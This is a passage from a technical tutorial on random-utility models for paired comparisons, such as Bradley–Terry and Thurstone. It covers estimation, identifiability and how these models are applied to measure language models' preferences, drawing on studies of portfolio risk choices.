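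The faster method depends on updating the weights one at a time. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) showed in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that it can fail to converge if the program updates all the weights together. This can happen with only two options. If A beats B 8 times in 10, the method sets A's weight to four times B's, and B's weight to a quarter of A's. If both weights start at 1, a simultaneous update changes them to 4 and 1/4, and the next update returns both to 1. The ratio of A's weight to B's then alternates between 16 and 1 and never reaches the correct value of 4. Updating A first and then B gives the correct ratio in one pass.

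The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression in which each comparison is coded +1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, so standard statistical software can also fit it, as *Bradley-Terry Models in R* explains. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes spectral methods, which use a random walk between options. At each step, the walk is more likely to move to an option that often beats the current one, so it spends most of its time at the strongest options. In our example, the time spent at A, B and C gives estimates of 2.21, 0.83 and 0, almost the same as those from maximum likelihood.

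### A separate dispersion for each option

The Thurstone model can also give each option its own dispersion, a version known as Case III. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted it to language models' choices between outcomes described in text. Case III needs at least four options, so we can't use it for our example. The argument for a concave likelihood no longer applies, because the model divides each gap in mean utility by an amount that depends on the two options' dispersions. A fitting program might therefore stop at a local peak, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

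In a second paper in 1951, Mosteller showed that if only one option's dispersion differs from the rest, wrongly assuming equal dispersions makes the averaging method misplace only that option. The others are still spaced correctly relative to one another, because each is compared with the same unusual option and the distances between them all change by the same factor. Gulliksen (1951), in *A Least Squares Solution for Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons*, extended the averaging method to unequal dispersions in general.

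### Penalties and priors

Many programs add a penalty that pulls the mean utilities towards each other. Often they subtract a multiple of the sum of the squared mean utilities from the log-likelihood. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the mean utilities come from a normal distribution. Chawla and colleagues used such a normal prior for the scores in each of their orderings.

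Newman uses a prior that is easier to picture, because it is equivalent to giving each player one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an average player. Nobody then has a perfect record, so the estimates are always finite. Adding these games to our example reduces the gap between A and C from 2.22 to 1.98 and the predicted share from 90% to 88%.

The effect is small here because each option has 20 real comparisons and only two fictitious ones. It matters more when an option has few comparisons or a perfect record. If A and B had been compared only ten times and A had won every time, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew. With Newman's prior, the estimated gap is 2.76, or a 94% share for A. The prior keeps the estimate finite, but its value comes as much from the two fictitious comparisons per option as from A's ten wins.

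### Observed shares as soft labels

A researcher can also fit the observed shares directly, without keeping the individual answers. For A and B, the program would maximize

0.8 log F(v(A) − v(B)) + 0.2 log F(v(B) − v(A)).

Machine-learning researchers call the 0.8 a soft label. With this label, the log-likelihood for the pair is the earlier one divided by ten, so soft labels give exactly the same estimates as the individual answers if every pair has the same number of comparisons. A hard label records only which option won the majority, so it would lose the difference between an 8–2 result and a 6–4 result. Hunter notes that Zermelo's method also works with fractional wins, so some analysts count a tie as half a win for each side.

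Soft labels can give too much weight to pairs with few comparisons. A pair compared twice with a share of 50% would count as much as a pair compared 100 times with the same share. Multiplying each pair's term by its number of comparisons fixes this.

### Mean utilities as functions of attributes

We can also calculate mean utilities from the options' attributes, as in McFadden's conditional logit. Suppose A, B and C are hotels with three, two and one stars, and that mean utility is β times the number of stars. The gaps from A to B and from B to C must then be equal, so we estimate one number instead of two. The best fit is β = 1.10, which predicts shares of 75%, 75% and 90%. These are less close to the observed shares of 80%, 70% and 90%, but the model can now also predict how a four-star hotel would do.

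The log-likelihood remains concave as long as mean utility is a weighted sum of attributes. Reward models for chatbots use a neural network instead of the weighted sum, so concavity is no longer guaranteed, but they can score responses that nobody has compared. Attributes can also describe the comparison instead of the option. Fang and colleagues' examples are playing at home and appearing higher in a list of search results. Including such an attribute lets the analyst separate an advantage of position from the option's own mean utility.

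### Standard errors

With only ten comparisons per pair, the estimates of the mean utilities are quite uncertain. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak measures this uncertainty, because a sharp peak rules out more values than a flat one. The standard errors for the logistic fit are as follows.

| Gap | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1.38 | 0.67 | 0.07 to 2.69 |
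| B − C | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.36 to 2.04 |
| A − C | 2.22 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 3.68 |

The interval for the difference between B and C includes zero, so we can't be confident that B is better. Halving the standard errors would take about 40 comparisons per pair. Indirect comparisons already reduce the standard errors, since the ten direct comparisons of A with C alone would give a standard error of 1.05.

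We have to calculate these standard errors for differences in utility because only differences affect the choices. A program that sets C's utility to zero may report a standard error of zero for C, but only because it put the origin there. The intervals rely on an approximation that works best with large samples, and they assume independent answers. If someone remembers her previous answer and repeats it, ten answers contain less information than ten independent ones would. An interval can also be narrow when the link function is wrong.

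### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Chawla and colleagues could ask about every pair because they had only 50 items in each set. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* make 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair ten times would take about 1.25 million questions.

A random design includes a random selection of pairs and compares the rest indirectly, so every option must connect to every other through some chain of selected pairs. According to Fang and colleagues, this requires around log(n)/n of all possible pairs for n options. For 500 options, that is about 1,550 pairs, with each option appearing in roughly six. At this threshold, about one option would still appear in no pairs on average, but doubling the number of pairs would almost eliminate the risk.

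Estimates can be imprecise even when comparisons connect all the options. Suppose we have 5,000 questions for 500 options with similar mean utilities. If we arranged the options in a ring and compared each neighbouring pair ten times, the standard error of the utility gap between options on opposite sides would be about 7 on the logistic scale, because errors add up along the chain. If we instead asked one question about each of 5,000 random pairs, the standard error of a typical gap would be about 0.65.

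An adaptive design uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. It usually favours close pairs, because their answers are hard to predict. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the gap between two utilities is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first option wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a 99–1 pair, so an answer about the even pair gives about 25 times as much information. Adaptive designs also favour options or pairs that have had few comparisons, because their utilities are more uncertain.

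These two aims can conflict. In our example, the gap between A and C has the largest standard error, but A wins so often that we would probably learn little from another answer. A simple compromise is to multiply p(1 − p) by the square of the standard error. For ten more comparisons, this gives 0.79 for B and C, 0.72 for A and B, and 0.49 for A and C, so we should ask about B and C next.

Mazeika and colleagues used an adaptive method that concentrates on the pairs likely to be most informative. They report that it was more accurate than random sampling with the same number of questions.

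Adaptive selection complicates the statistics because, as Fang and colleagues note, the usual analysis assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the options' utilities. If the design uses only the recorded answers to choose the next pair, the likelihood keeps the same form and we can maximize it as before. But the ordinary standard errors may be wrong, and some mistakes can persist. For example, if an option loses its first few comparisons by chance, the program may rank it far below the others and stop including it in comparisons.

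### How adaptive selection changes the accuracy figure

To test a fitted model, researchers often hide some pairs and check whether the model predicts the majority choice in each. In our example, we could hide the ten comparisons of A with C. The other two pairs have odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts odds of 9.3 to 1 for A over C, or a 90.3% share. The model predicts the majority choice correctly, and its predicted share is close to the observed 90%.

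With more options, accuracy depends on which pairs the researcher hides. For example, assume the fitted model is exactly right and each hidden pair has nine answers. If the true share for a pair is 95%, the model will almost always predict the majority correctly. If the true share is 55%, it will do so only 62% of the time, because the less popular option often gets a majority by chance. The same model would therefore score 96% if a tenth of the hidden pairs had 55% shares and the rest had 95% shares, but 66% if those proportions were reversed.

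An adaptive design that concentrates on close pairs can therefore lower accuracy if the hidden pairs come from the same selection, even though the fitted model may be no worse than one with a higher score on random pairs. Comparing two language models raises the same problem, since an adaptive program may ask them about different pairs. A researcher can avoid this by setting aside the same random sample of pairs for both before the adaptive selection begins. Accuracy on that sample estimates how well each fitted model predicts a randomly chosen pair, and the program can still choose its questions from all the other pairs.

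## What binary choices can and cannot identify

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it to a single value. More answers shrink the standard errors, but they can't show which of two sets of utilities is correct if both predict exactly the same choices. Cheng, Yang and Hsu (2025), in *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions*, call such sets "empirically indistinguishable". No estimation method can then be relied on to approach the true values, however large the sample.

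### No natural zero

Only differences in mean utility affect choices, so the data don't determine where zero lies. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) fits a Thurstone model to the choices of 303 students in Vienna between six universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm set to zero, London's estimate is 0.98 and Paris's is 0.56. With London set to zero, Paris's estimate is −0.42 and Stockholm's is −0.98. Both versions predict that students choose London over Paris 66% of the time.

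Stockholm's zero therefore doesn't mean that the students were indifferent to going there. They may have liked all six universities or dreaded all six. If age lowered the appeal of every university by the same amount, the choices also couldn't show that older students were less keen to go abroad.

A researcher can give zero a meaning by adding an option such as staying in Vienna and setting its utility to zero. A positive utility for a university then means that students would, on average, rather go there than stay in Vienna.

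The same problem arises when combining studies. Cattelan explains that we can't place the drinks from two studies on one scale unless at least one drink appears in both. One shared drink lets us align the two origins. To check that the units also match, we need two shared drinks, so that we can compare the gap between them in each study.

### Utilities in units of noise

Multiplying all the mean utilities and all the dispersions by the same number also leaves every choice probability unchanged. A chooser who picks A over B 60% of the time could have mean utilities 0.36 apart and dispersions of 1, or mean utilities 3.6 apart and dispersions of 10. Case V sets the dispersions to 1, which makes the chooser's noise the unit of measurement.

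Language models provide a clear example because their users can often adjust the noise with a setting called temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, or odds of 4 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the share to 67%. A researcher who fitted the Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers would find that the utility gap had halved, although the language model's internal scores for the two answers hadn't changed. In Buchanan and Foster's version of the model, utility has a scale of its own, and the choice probabilities depend only on that scale divided by the temperature.

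It is hard to compare the strength of two choosers' preferences from their binary choices alone. Suppose Anna picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, while Ben's shares are 66% and 55%. Under Case V, Anna's utility gaps are 1.19 and 0.36, and Ben's are about half as large. Ben may care half as much about the options, or he may care just as much and answer with twice the noise. He could also care more than Anna, if his answers are noisy enough.

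We can still compare their rankings, and we can compare the relative sizes of their gaps because the unit cancels out of the ratio. Both rank A above B and B above C, and for both the gap between A and B is about 3.3 times the gap between B and C.

A researcher could rescale Anna's and Ben's utilities so that A and C are equally far apart for both, but this would assume that the difference matters equally to both of them, which the choices can't show.

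### Separate dispersions

If each option has its own dispersion, even the ratio between one chooser's gaps can be ambiguous. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. With independent normal noise, both of these solutions reproduce all three shares:

| | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Dispersions of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86, 0.82, 0.86 |
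| Solution 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.43, 1.07, 0.52 |

B is halfway between A and C in the first solution, but closer to C in the second. With three options, Case III has only three equations for its four unknowns. A fourth option would supply enough equations, though Cheng and colleagues point out that having as many equations as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient for identification.

Binary choices cannot identify the dispersions of utility when all the options have the same mean, because every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the dispersions are.

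The problem can remain when only some of the means are equal. Suppose A and B have mean utilities of 1, C and D have mean utilities of 0, and all four have a noise variance of 1. A and B are each chosen over C or D 76% of the time. If we raise the variances of A and B to 1.5 and lower those of C and D to 0.5, the two variances in any comparison between the pairs still add up to 2, so the share is still 76%. Comparisons within each pair remain at 50%. We therefore can't tell whether the better options are also more variable, and adding more options at either of these two levels wouldn't help.

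When means are close but not equal, the dispersions may be identified in principle but very hard to estimate. With a gap of 0.1, the better option wins 52.8% of the time if both dispersions are 1, and 50.9% if both are 3. Even if we knew the gap, we would need about 2,800 comparisons for the difference between these shares to reach two standard errors.

Combinations of answers can reveal more than the separate shares. Suppose A, B and C have equal means, and each person in a group forms one impression of each option and uses it in every comparison. If all the dispersions are equal, 67% of people will either prefer A to both B and C or prefer both to A. If A's dispersion is three times as large as the others, this rises to 86%, because people with an unusually high or low opinion of A apply it in both comparisons. Researchers can detect this difference only if they record which answers came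 from the same person and the impressions last from one question to the next. If people form new impressions for each question, the figure is 50% in both cases.

### Correlations that leave every choice unchanged

Even these richer data can't fully determine how the noise in different options is correlated. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, worked out which sets of variances and covariances can't be told apart using rankings. Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, did the same for paired comparisons in which each person judges every pair.

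To construct an equivalent set, choose a number d(i) for each option. Add 2d(i) to the variance of option i, and add d(i) + d(j) to the covariance between options i and j. The variance of the difference U(i) − U(j) is

variance of i + variance of j − 2 × covariance of i and j.

The two variances add 2d(i) + 2d(j) to this expression, and the covariance term subtracts the same amount. The distribution of every difference and all the choice probabilities therefore stay the same. The only restriction is that the new numbers must still form a valid set of variances and covariances.

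Cattelan gives an example with three options. The d values are −1/8, 1/4 and 1/8.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 1.5, 1.25 |
| Covariance of A and B | 0 | 0.125 |
| Covariance of A and C | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of B and C | 0 | 0.375 |
| Variance of the difference for each pair | 2 | 2 |

The "before" column is Case V, with independent noise and equal dispersions. In the "after" column, the dispersions are unequal and some of the noise is correlated. A good fit to Case V therefore doesn't show that its assumptions are true. The gaps in mean utility are the same in both columns, but they would differ if we used A's dispersion as the unit, since it falls from 1 to 0.87.

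In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) analyse how 57 psychology students at a Spanish university ranked academic, clinical, educational and industrial psychology as careers. The simplest model that fitted the rankings was Case V, which treats the utilities of the careers as uncorrelated. But Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt constructed an equivalent model in which all four utilities were correlated, so we can't conclude from the rankings that students' liking for one career is unrelated to their liking for another.

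A bad fit can be more informative. In another of their examples, 294 Spanish students chose between seven small cars in all 21 pairings. Case III fitted badly, which also rules out every model equivalent to it. A model with unrestricted correlations fitted well, so the students apparently did not evaluate the cars independently. But the size of a single correlation has no meaning by itself, because the data identify only the relative variances of the differences. These show how similarly people respond to one pair of cars compared with another.

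Assuming that all the correlations are zero rules out the equivalent versions with correlated noise, and Cheng and colleagues report that Tsai proved Cases III and V to be identifiable. The fitted dispersions then depend on that assumption. An option may have a large fitted dispersion because reactions to it vary, or because the other options resemble one another, like the two buses.

### When no finite estimate exists

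Identification is about what unlimited data could determine. With limited data, maximum likelihood can fail to give a finite estimate even when the model is identified. The simplest case is the earlier example, in which A won all ten comparisons with B.

In 1957, Lester Ford found the general condition under which Bradley–Terry estimates are finite. Butler and Whelan explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2000) that it holds unless we can split the options into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the same condition using a diagram with an arrow from each winner to the option it beat. The estimates are finite if we can follow the arrows from any option to any other. The condition is the same whichever option's utility we set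 to zero.

For example, suppose A and B have each beaten the other at least once, as have C and D, but A and B have won all their comparisons with C and D, so no arrows lead from C or D back to A or B. The estimated gap within each pair is finite, but the estimated gap between the pairs is infinite. A single win for C over A would make all the estimates finite.

Some predictions can also be arbitrary. If A and B have both beaten C every time but have never met, any probability of A beating B fits the data equally well, including 0 and 1. The fitting program may not report any of this. Butler and Whelan write that when a program reaches its step limit, the usual reason is that some estimates aren't finite. The gap it prints then depends mostly on when it stopped.

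*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that researchers can check Ford's condition only after they have all the results. Beforehand, they can estimate how likely it is to hold. Han and colleagues give a lower limit on the probability that both options win at least once in every pair, which is a stricter requirement than Ford's condition. Suppose we compare every pair of ten options 100 times, and the true odds are never more extreme than 9 to 1. The estimates will then be finite with a probability of at least 99.8%. If the odds can be as extreme as 99 to 1, the lower limit is uninformative at 100 comparisons per pair and reaches 99.6% at 1,000.

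If a chooser always picks A over B, we can infer that A is better for her, but her choices put no upper limit on how much better, however many times we ask.

### How a prior sets the size of a gap

With a normal prior the estimate is always finite, but its size depends on how wide the prior is. Suppose A beats B ten times out of ten, and we use the logistic link with a normal prior on the gap, centred on zero. If the prior has a variance of 1, the best estimate is about 1.6, or a predicted share of 84% for A. If the variance is 100, the estimate is about 5.2, or a share of 99.5%.

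The estimate also depends on how many times we ask.

| Result for A | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 10 | Prior variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wins out of 10 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 wins out of 100 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 wins out of 1,000 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 9.3 |

Asking ten times as many questions has exactly the same effect as multiplying the prior variance by ten. If a chooser always gives the same answer to the same question, her fitted utilities can therefore spread out just because the researcher asked more questions.

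Other remedies give different estimates. Cattelan mentions David Firth's correction, which was originally meant to reduce bias but also keeps the estimates finite. For a single pair, it amounts to adding half a win to each side, which gives a gap of 3.0.

The problem is more serious when a chooser is consistent about many options. Suppose someone always prefers more money, and we ask her ten times about each pairing of $1,000,000, $101 and $100. The top option wins all 20 of its comparisons, the middle option wins 10 and loses 10, and the bottom option loses all 20. If we give each option the same normal prior, then by symmetry the fitted utility gap between $1,000,000 and $101 will be the same as the gap between $101 and $100. This spacing comes from the prior, because the answers contain only a ranking.

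We can measure the size of a preference because choices are noisy. As a chooser becomes more consistent, her choices give us better evidence of how she ranks the options but worse evidence of how much more she prefers one to another.

### Gaps without a link function

Even when no share is close to 100%, the relative sizes of the gaps depend on the link function. This table compares the gaps implied by different shares under each of the four links discussed earlier.

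| Link | Gap at 80% divided by gap at 60% | Gap at 99% divided by gap at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Normal | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Logistic | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Cauchy | 4.2 | 23 |

The links roughly agree for moderate shares but differ for extreme ones. Under the Cauchy link, the gap implied by a 99% share is 23 times the gap implied by an 80% share, while under the normal link it is less than three times as large. Data on more options can rule out some links, but as we saw, distinguishing the normal from the logistic takes a lot of data.

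Even without choosing a link, we can draw weaker conclusions. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, a larger share means a larger gap, and equal shares mean equal gaps. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, B must be closer to C than to A, although we can't say how much closer. With many closely spaced options, such comparisons could determine the scale quite precisely.

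If the noise can have any distribution, the shares may not even show which option has the higher mean utility. Suppose U(A) − U(B) is 1 on 60% of occasions and −3 on the other 40%. A is chosen more often, but its mean utility is 0.6 lower than B's.

Researchers can assume less about the link function when they have data on the options' attributes. Charles Manski's maximum score method, from 1975, finds the attribute weights that most often give the chosen option the higher calculated utility. It assumes that the noise favours neither option, so that the median difference in noise is zero, but it doesn't assume a particular curve. The method recovers the relative sizes of the weights if at least one attribute varies enough. Rosa Matzkin showed in 1992 that researchers can also drop the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of attributes, if they know enough about the general shape of the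 utility function.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) applies this approach to paired comparisons, with a separate mean utility for each option and noise of unknown shape. It fixes the unit by giving one continuous attribute a weight of 1. Whether the utilities are identified also depends on the range of the attributes.

Suppose the attribute is A's price advantage. In every comparison, A is either $2 to $5 cheaper than B or $2 to $5 more expensive, and the noise is at most $1 either way. The chooser will always take the cheaper option, whether A is worth 90 cents more to her than B apart from price or 90 cents less. To learn which is true, we would need comparisons with smaller price differences.

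### Two levels of risk aversion behind one share

Assuming a link function doesn't always solve the problem, particularly if the parameter of interest affects utility in a complicated way. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) showed this for risk aversion in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*.

Suppose someone chooses between $3 for certain and a coin flip that pays $1.50 or $6. A standard formula for the utility of x dollars is

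u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

with log x in place of the formula when r = 1. Higher values of r mean more aversion to risk. Someone without noise would take the coin flip if r is below 1 and the certain $3 if r is above 1.

If we add independent Gumbel noise with a scale of 0.05 to the expected utility of each option, the probability of choosing the certain $3 is as follows.

| r | Probability of choosing the certain $3 |
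|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 61% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 51% |

The probability rises until r is about 2 and then falls back towards 50%. As r grows, the formula gives all these sums utilities closer to zero, so the difference between the options shrinks while the noise stays the same. A share of 61% could therefore come from someone who is mildly averse to risk or from someone who is extremely averse to it. We can't tell which from this pair alone, but we might be able to from choices between other gambles.

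Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the noise to r itself. The chooser's risk aversion then varies slightly from one choice to the next, and she takes the $3 whenever r is above 1. If her typical r rises, she chooses the $3 more often. Buchanan and Foster instead measure language models' attitudes to risk with a utility function that is linear in the risk parameter, so the difference in utility between two investments doesn't shrink to zero as risk aversion increases.

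### Questions and data that identify more

Repeated questions let us fit a separate model to each person, but they don't determine the unit of utility. Asking Ben another thousand times would make our estimate of 66% more precise, but we still wouldn't know whether he has weak preferences or noisy ones.

An attribute with a known unit, such as money, can provide a different scale. Suppose we ask Anna and Ben to choose between A and B, with a varying amount of money added to B. Each picks A half the time when the added money is $30, so A is worth $30 more than B to each of them. If the noise in Anna's comparisons has a standard deviation of $20 and the noise in Ben's has one of $60, then with no money added, Anna will pick A 93% of the time and Ben only 69%. Case V would make Anna's gap between A and B three times as large as Ben's, even though the gaps are equal in dollars. Equal dollar gaps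 still don't show that the difference matters equally to both, since $30 may mean much more to one of them than to the other.

Graded answers offer another possible unit. Cheng and colleagues show that when there are more than two possible answers, we can fix the boundaries of the extreme ones instead of the size of the noise. Suppose people can answer "A is clearly better", "about equal" or "B is clearly better", and that everyone takes "clearly" to mean a difference of more than 1. The following two people would both choose A 80% of the time if they had to pick A or B.

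| Mean difference | Standard deviation | A clearly better | About equal | B clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3.37 | 4 | 72% | 14% | 14% |

The graded answers show that the second person has a larger gap and more noise, provided both people use "clearly" in the same way. Otherwise, someone who likes strong language would look like someone with strong preferences.

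Lotteries can measure the relative sizes of utility gaps without inferring them from the noise. Suppose a chooser ranks A above B and B above C. We offer her B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability q and C otherwise, and we vary q until she picks each option half the time. If she values a lottery at its expected utility and the noise favours neither side, B's utility is then a fraction q of the way from C's to A's. This could distinguish the two solutions for the chooser with shares of 80%, 80% and 95%. She would be evenly split at q = 0.5 under the first solution, which puts B halfway between A and C, and at q = 0.4 under the second.

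The method needs only the point where the choices split evenly, so it works however noisy the chooser is, even for the person who always prefers more money. Its weakness is that it assumes expected utility. People often give too much weight to small probabilities, and the resulting error would look like a fact about B.

Response times can help when we know little about the noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) assume that people answer faster when the difference between the utilities is larger on that occasion, so quick answers indicate large differences. Suppose that, for every time limit, the chooser picked A within the limit more often than she picked B. Then differences above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B, so A must have the higher mean utility.

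Response times help in the earlier case, where A won 60% of the time but had the lower mean utility. B won by a margin of 3, so its wins would be fast, while A's narrow wins would be slow. Among choices made within a short time limit, B would therefore win more often. From this we could tell that we shouldn't infer a higher mean utility for A from its overall majority.

Response times are unlikely to help with a language model that answers with a single letter, because it does much the same amount of computation whether the options are close or far apart in utility. For some models, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it by repeating the question. This removes the sampling error, but the scale for converting the model's scores to utilities is still unknown.

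## Turning a language model's answers into choice data

To fit a random-utility model to a language model's answers, a researcher needs pairs of options and the share of comparisons that each option won, the same kind of data Thurstone collected from his students. The researcher has to make several decisions about how to ask for these comparisons, and some of them change the fitted utilities.

### From a prompt to a share

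Mazeika and colleagues describe each outcome in a sentence, such as "You receive a kayak." They show the language model two outcomes, labeled Option A and Option B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". They run each prompt ten times. They also swap the two outcomes, so that each appears as Option A.

Suppose the other outcome is ten terabytes of cloud storage, and the answers come out as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

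| Order | Answers of "A" | Answers of "B" | Kayak chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak listed as A | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Kayak listed as B | 4 | 6 | 60% |

The kayak wins 15 of the 20 comparisons, so the data point for this pair is 75%. If the researcher records only that figure, nobody can tell that the answers depended on the order.

Buchanan and Foster asked language models to choose between two investment portfolios and ended the prompt with "I choose Option", so the next token (the next word or piece of a word a model produces) should be a letter. For open-weight models, whose parameters are public, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each letter directly from a single calculation. When a model had several tokens for the same letter, for example with and without a space in front, they added those tokens' probabilities. For most of the closed models, they had to repeat each question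 20 to 50 times and count the answers.

### Logits, temperature and Gumbel noise

Before producing a token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. The softmax rule turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / [sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over all tokens j]

Here u(i) is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature. If we write w(i) for exp(u(i)/τ), this is Luce's formula, with the whole vocabulary as the menu. In the derivation with alarm clocks, the utility behind that formula was log w(i) plus standard Gumbel noise, which here is u(i)/τ + e(i). Multiplying every utility by τ doesn't change which one is highest, so we can also write

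U(i) = u(i) + τe(i).

Sampling a token is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. The logit corresponds to the mean utility, and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

This explains the earlier example, in which raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the odds from 4:1 to 2:1. Lowering it to 0.5 would raise them to 16:1, so the model would give the more likely answer 94% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the answer with the larger logit approaches 1, and repeating the question shows only which logit is larger. Some sampling settings drop unlikely tokens before drawing one. Buchanan and Foster turned these off because they would break the equivalence by giving rare answers a probability of zero.

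Mazeika and colleagues ran most of their experiments at a temperature of 1. When they tried other temperatures on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted mean utilities had correlations above 0.99 with the originals. Correlation does not depend on the unit of measurement, so this shows that the relative spacing of the outcomes was stable, but not that the gaps stayed the same size.

### What the equivalence leaves open

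The equivalence holds for any set of logits, including those of a language model with random parameters. It describes how a sampling program draws a token from given logits, so it is not evidence that the logits reflect stable values.

The logits are also specific to the labels in a particular prompt. When the kayak moves from Option A to Option B, the language model computes new logits, and the softmax rule doesn't require "B" to have the same advantage that "A" had. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, or 2,450 prompts with both orders, and each prompt has its own logit gap. A random-utility model with a single correction for position has to fit all 2,450 gaps with 50 numbers. Whether it can is an empirical question, and Buchanan and Foster likewise treat consistency across prompts as something to test.

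The equivalence holds only for a single token, so it doesn't extend to an answer that follows sampled reasoning. Suppose a language model's reasoning on a question argues for A 70% of the time, and its final letter nearly always agrees with the reasoning. A researcher who repeats the question will record A about 70% of the time. But the logits at the final letter will give one option or the other a probability near 1 each time, because they depend on the reasoning that came before. Temperature also affects every token of the reasoning, so it no longer just rescales a single gap.

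### Twelve language models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five closed ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They created 170 hypothetical portfolios with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. In each question, they gave the model these two numbers for each portfolio and asked for the letter of the preferred one, without any reasoning.

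They first checked six conditions that choices should meet if each portfolio has a stable utility. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Condition | What it requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the listed letters | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is favoured | 1.000 | 1.000 |
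| Transitivity | If A is favoured over B and B over C, A is favoured over C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the choice passes through an even split | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their odds unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The language models did well on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, and badly on reflexivity and independence, partly because the last two tests are stricter. The first three tests depend only on which option is favoured, after a correction for position. Transitivity here is the weak stochastic transitivity described earlier, and the continuity test is easy to pass because it starts with a portfolio worse than the reference and ends with a better one. The reflexivity and independence tests depend on the exact odds, so failing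 them casts doubt mainly on the size of the utility gaps between options, which a random-utility model is supposed to measure.

Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score, 0.122, which corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds between two portfolios when a third, plainly worse one is added. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17%.

Across all twelve models, the correlation between scores on reflexivity (which tests sensitivity to position) and independence (which tests sensitivity to a third option) is only about 0.24, although Buchanan and Foster suggest that the two sensitivities go together. Gemma 4 fits their suggestion, with nearly the worst possible score on both. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on independence, and Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327.

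They then estimated attitudes to risk by giving a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

Multiplying V by a scale factor, κ, converts it into logits. A positive β means aversion to risk, and all twelve estimates were positive, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

We can illustrate this range with two portfolios, one with an 8% return and a standard deviation of 15%, and a riskier one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 30%. With any effect of position removed, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 14B picks the riskier portfolio 72% of the time and Ministral 3 picks it 39% of the time. The scale factors differed even more. One extra unit of V adds 1.48 to Gemma 4's logit but only 0.04 to Llama 3.1 8B's. The units cancel out of β, so we can compare risk aversion across language models,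 provided the formula is right for all of them.

Some of the estimates depended heavily on wording. When Buchanan and Foster put the same numbers in a compact list, the estimate for Ministral 3 fell from 0.011 to 0.004, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is barely distinguishable from indifference to risk. For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variance in the logit gaps on pairs selected to make the estimates precise, but 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random from the same portfolios.

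Estimated risk aversion also changed when Buchanan and Foster let four of the open-weight models explain themselves before answering. It fell by nearly half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. They describe what they measured as a language model's default preference before it reasons, and these results suggest that their estimates shouldn't be assumed to hold once it does.

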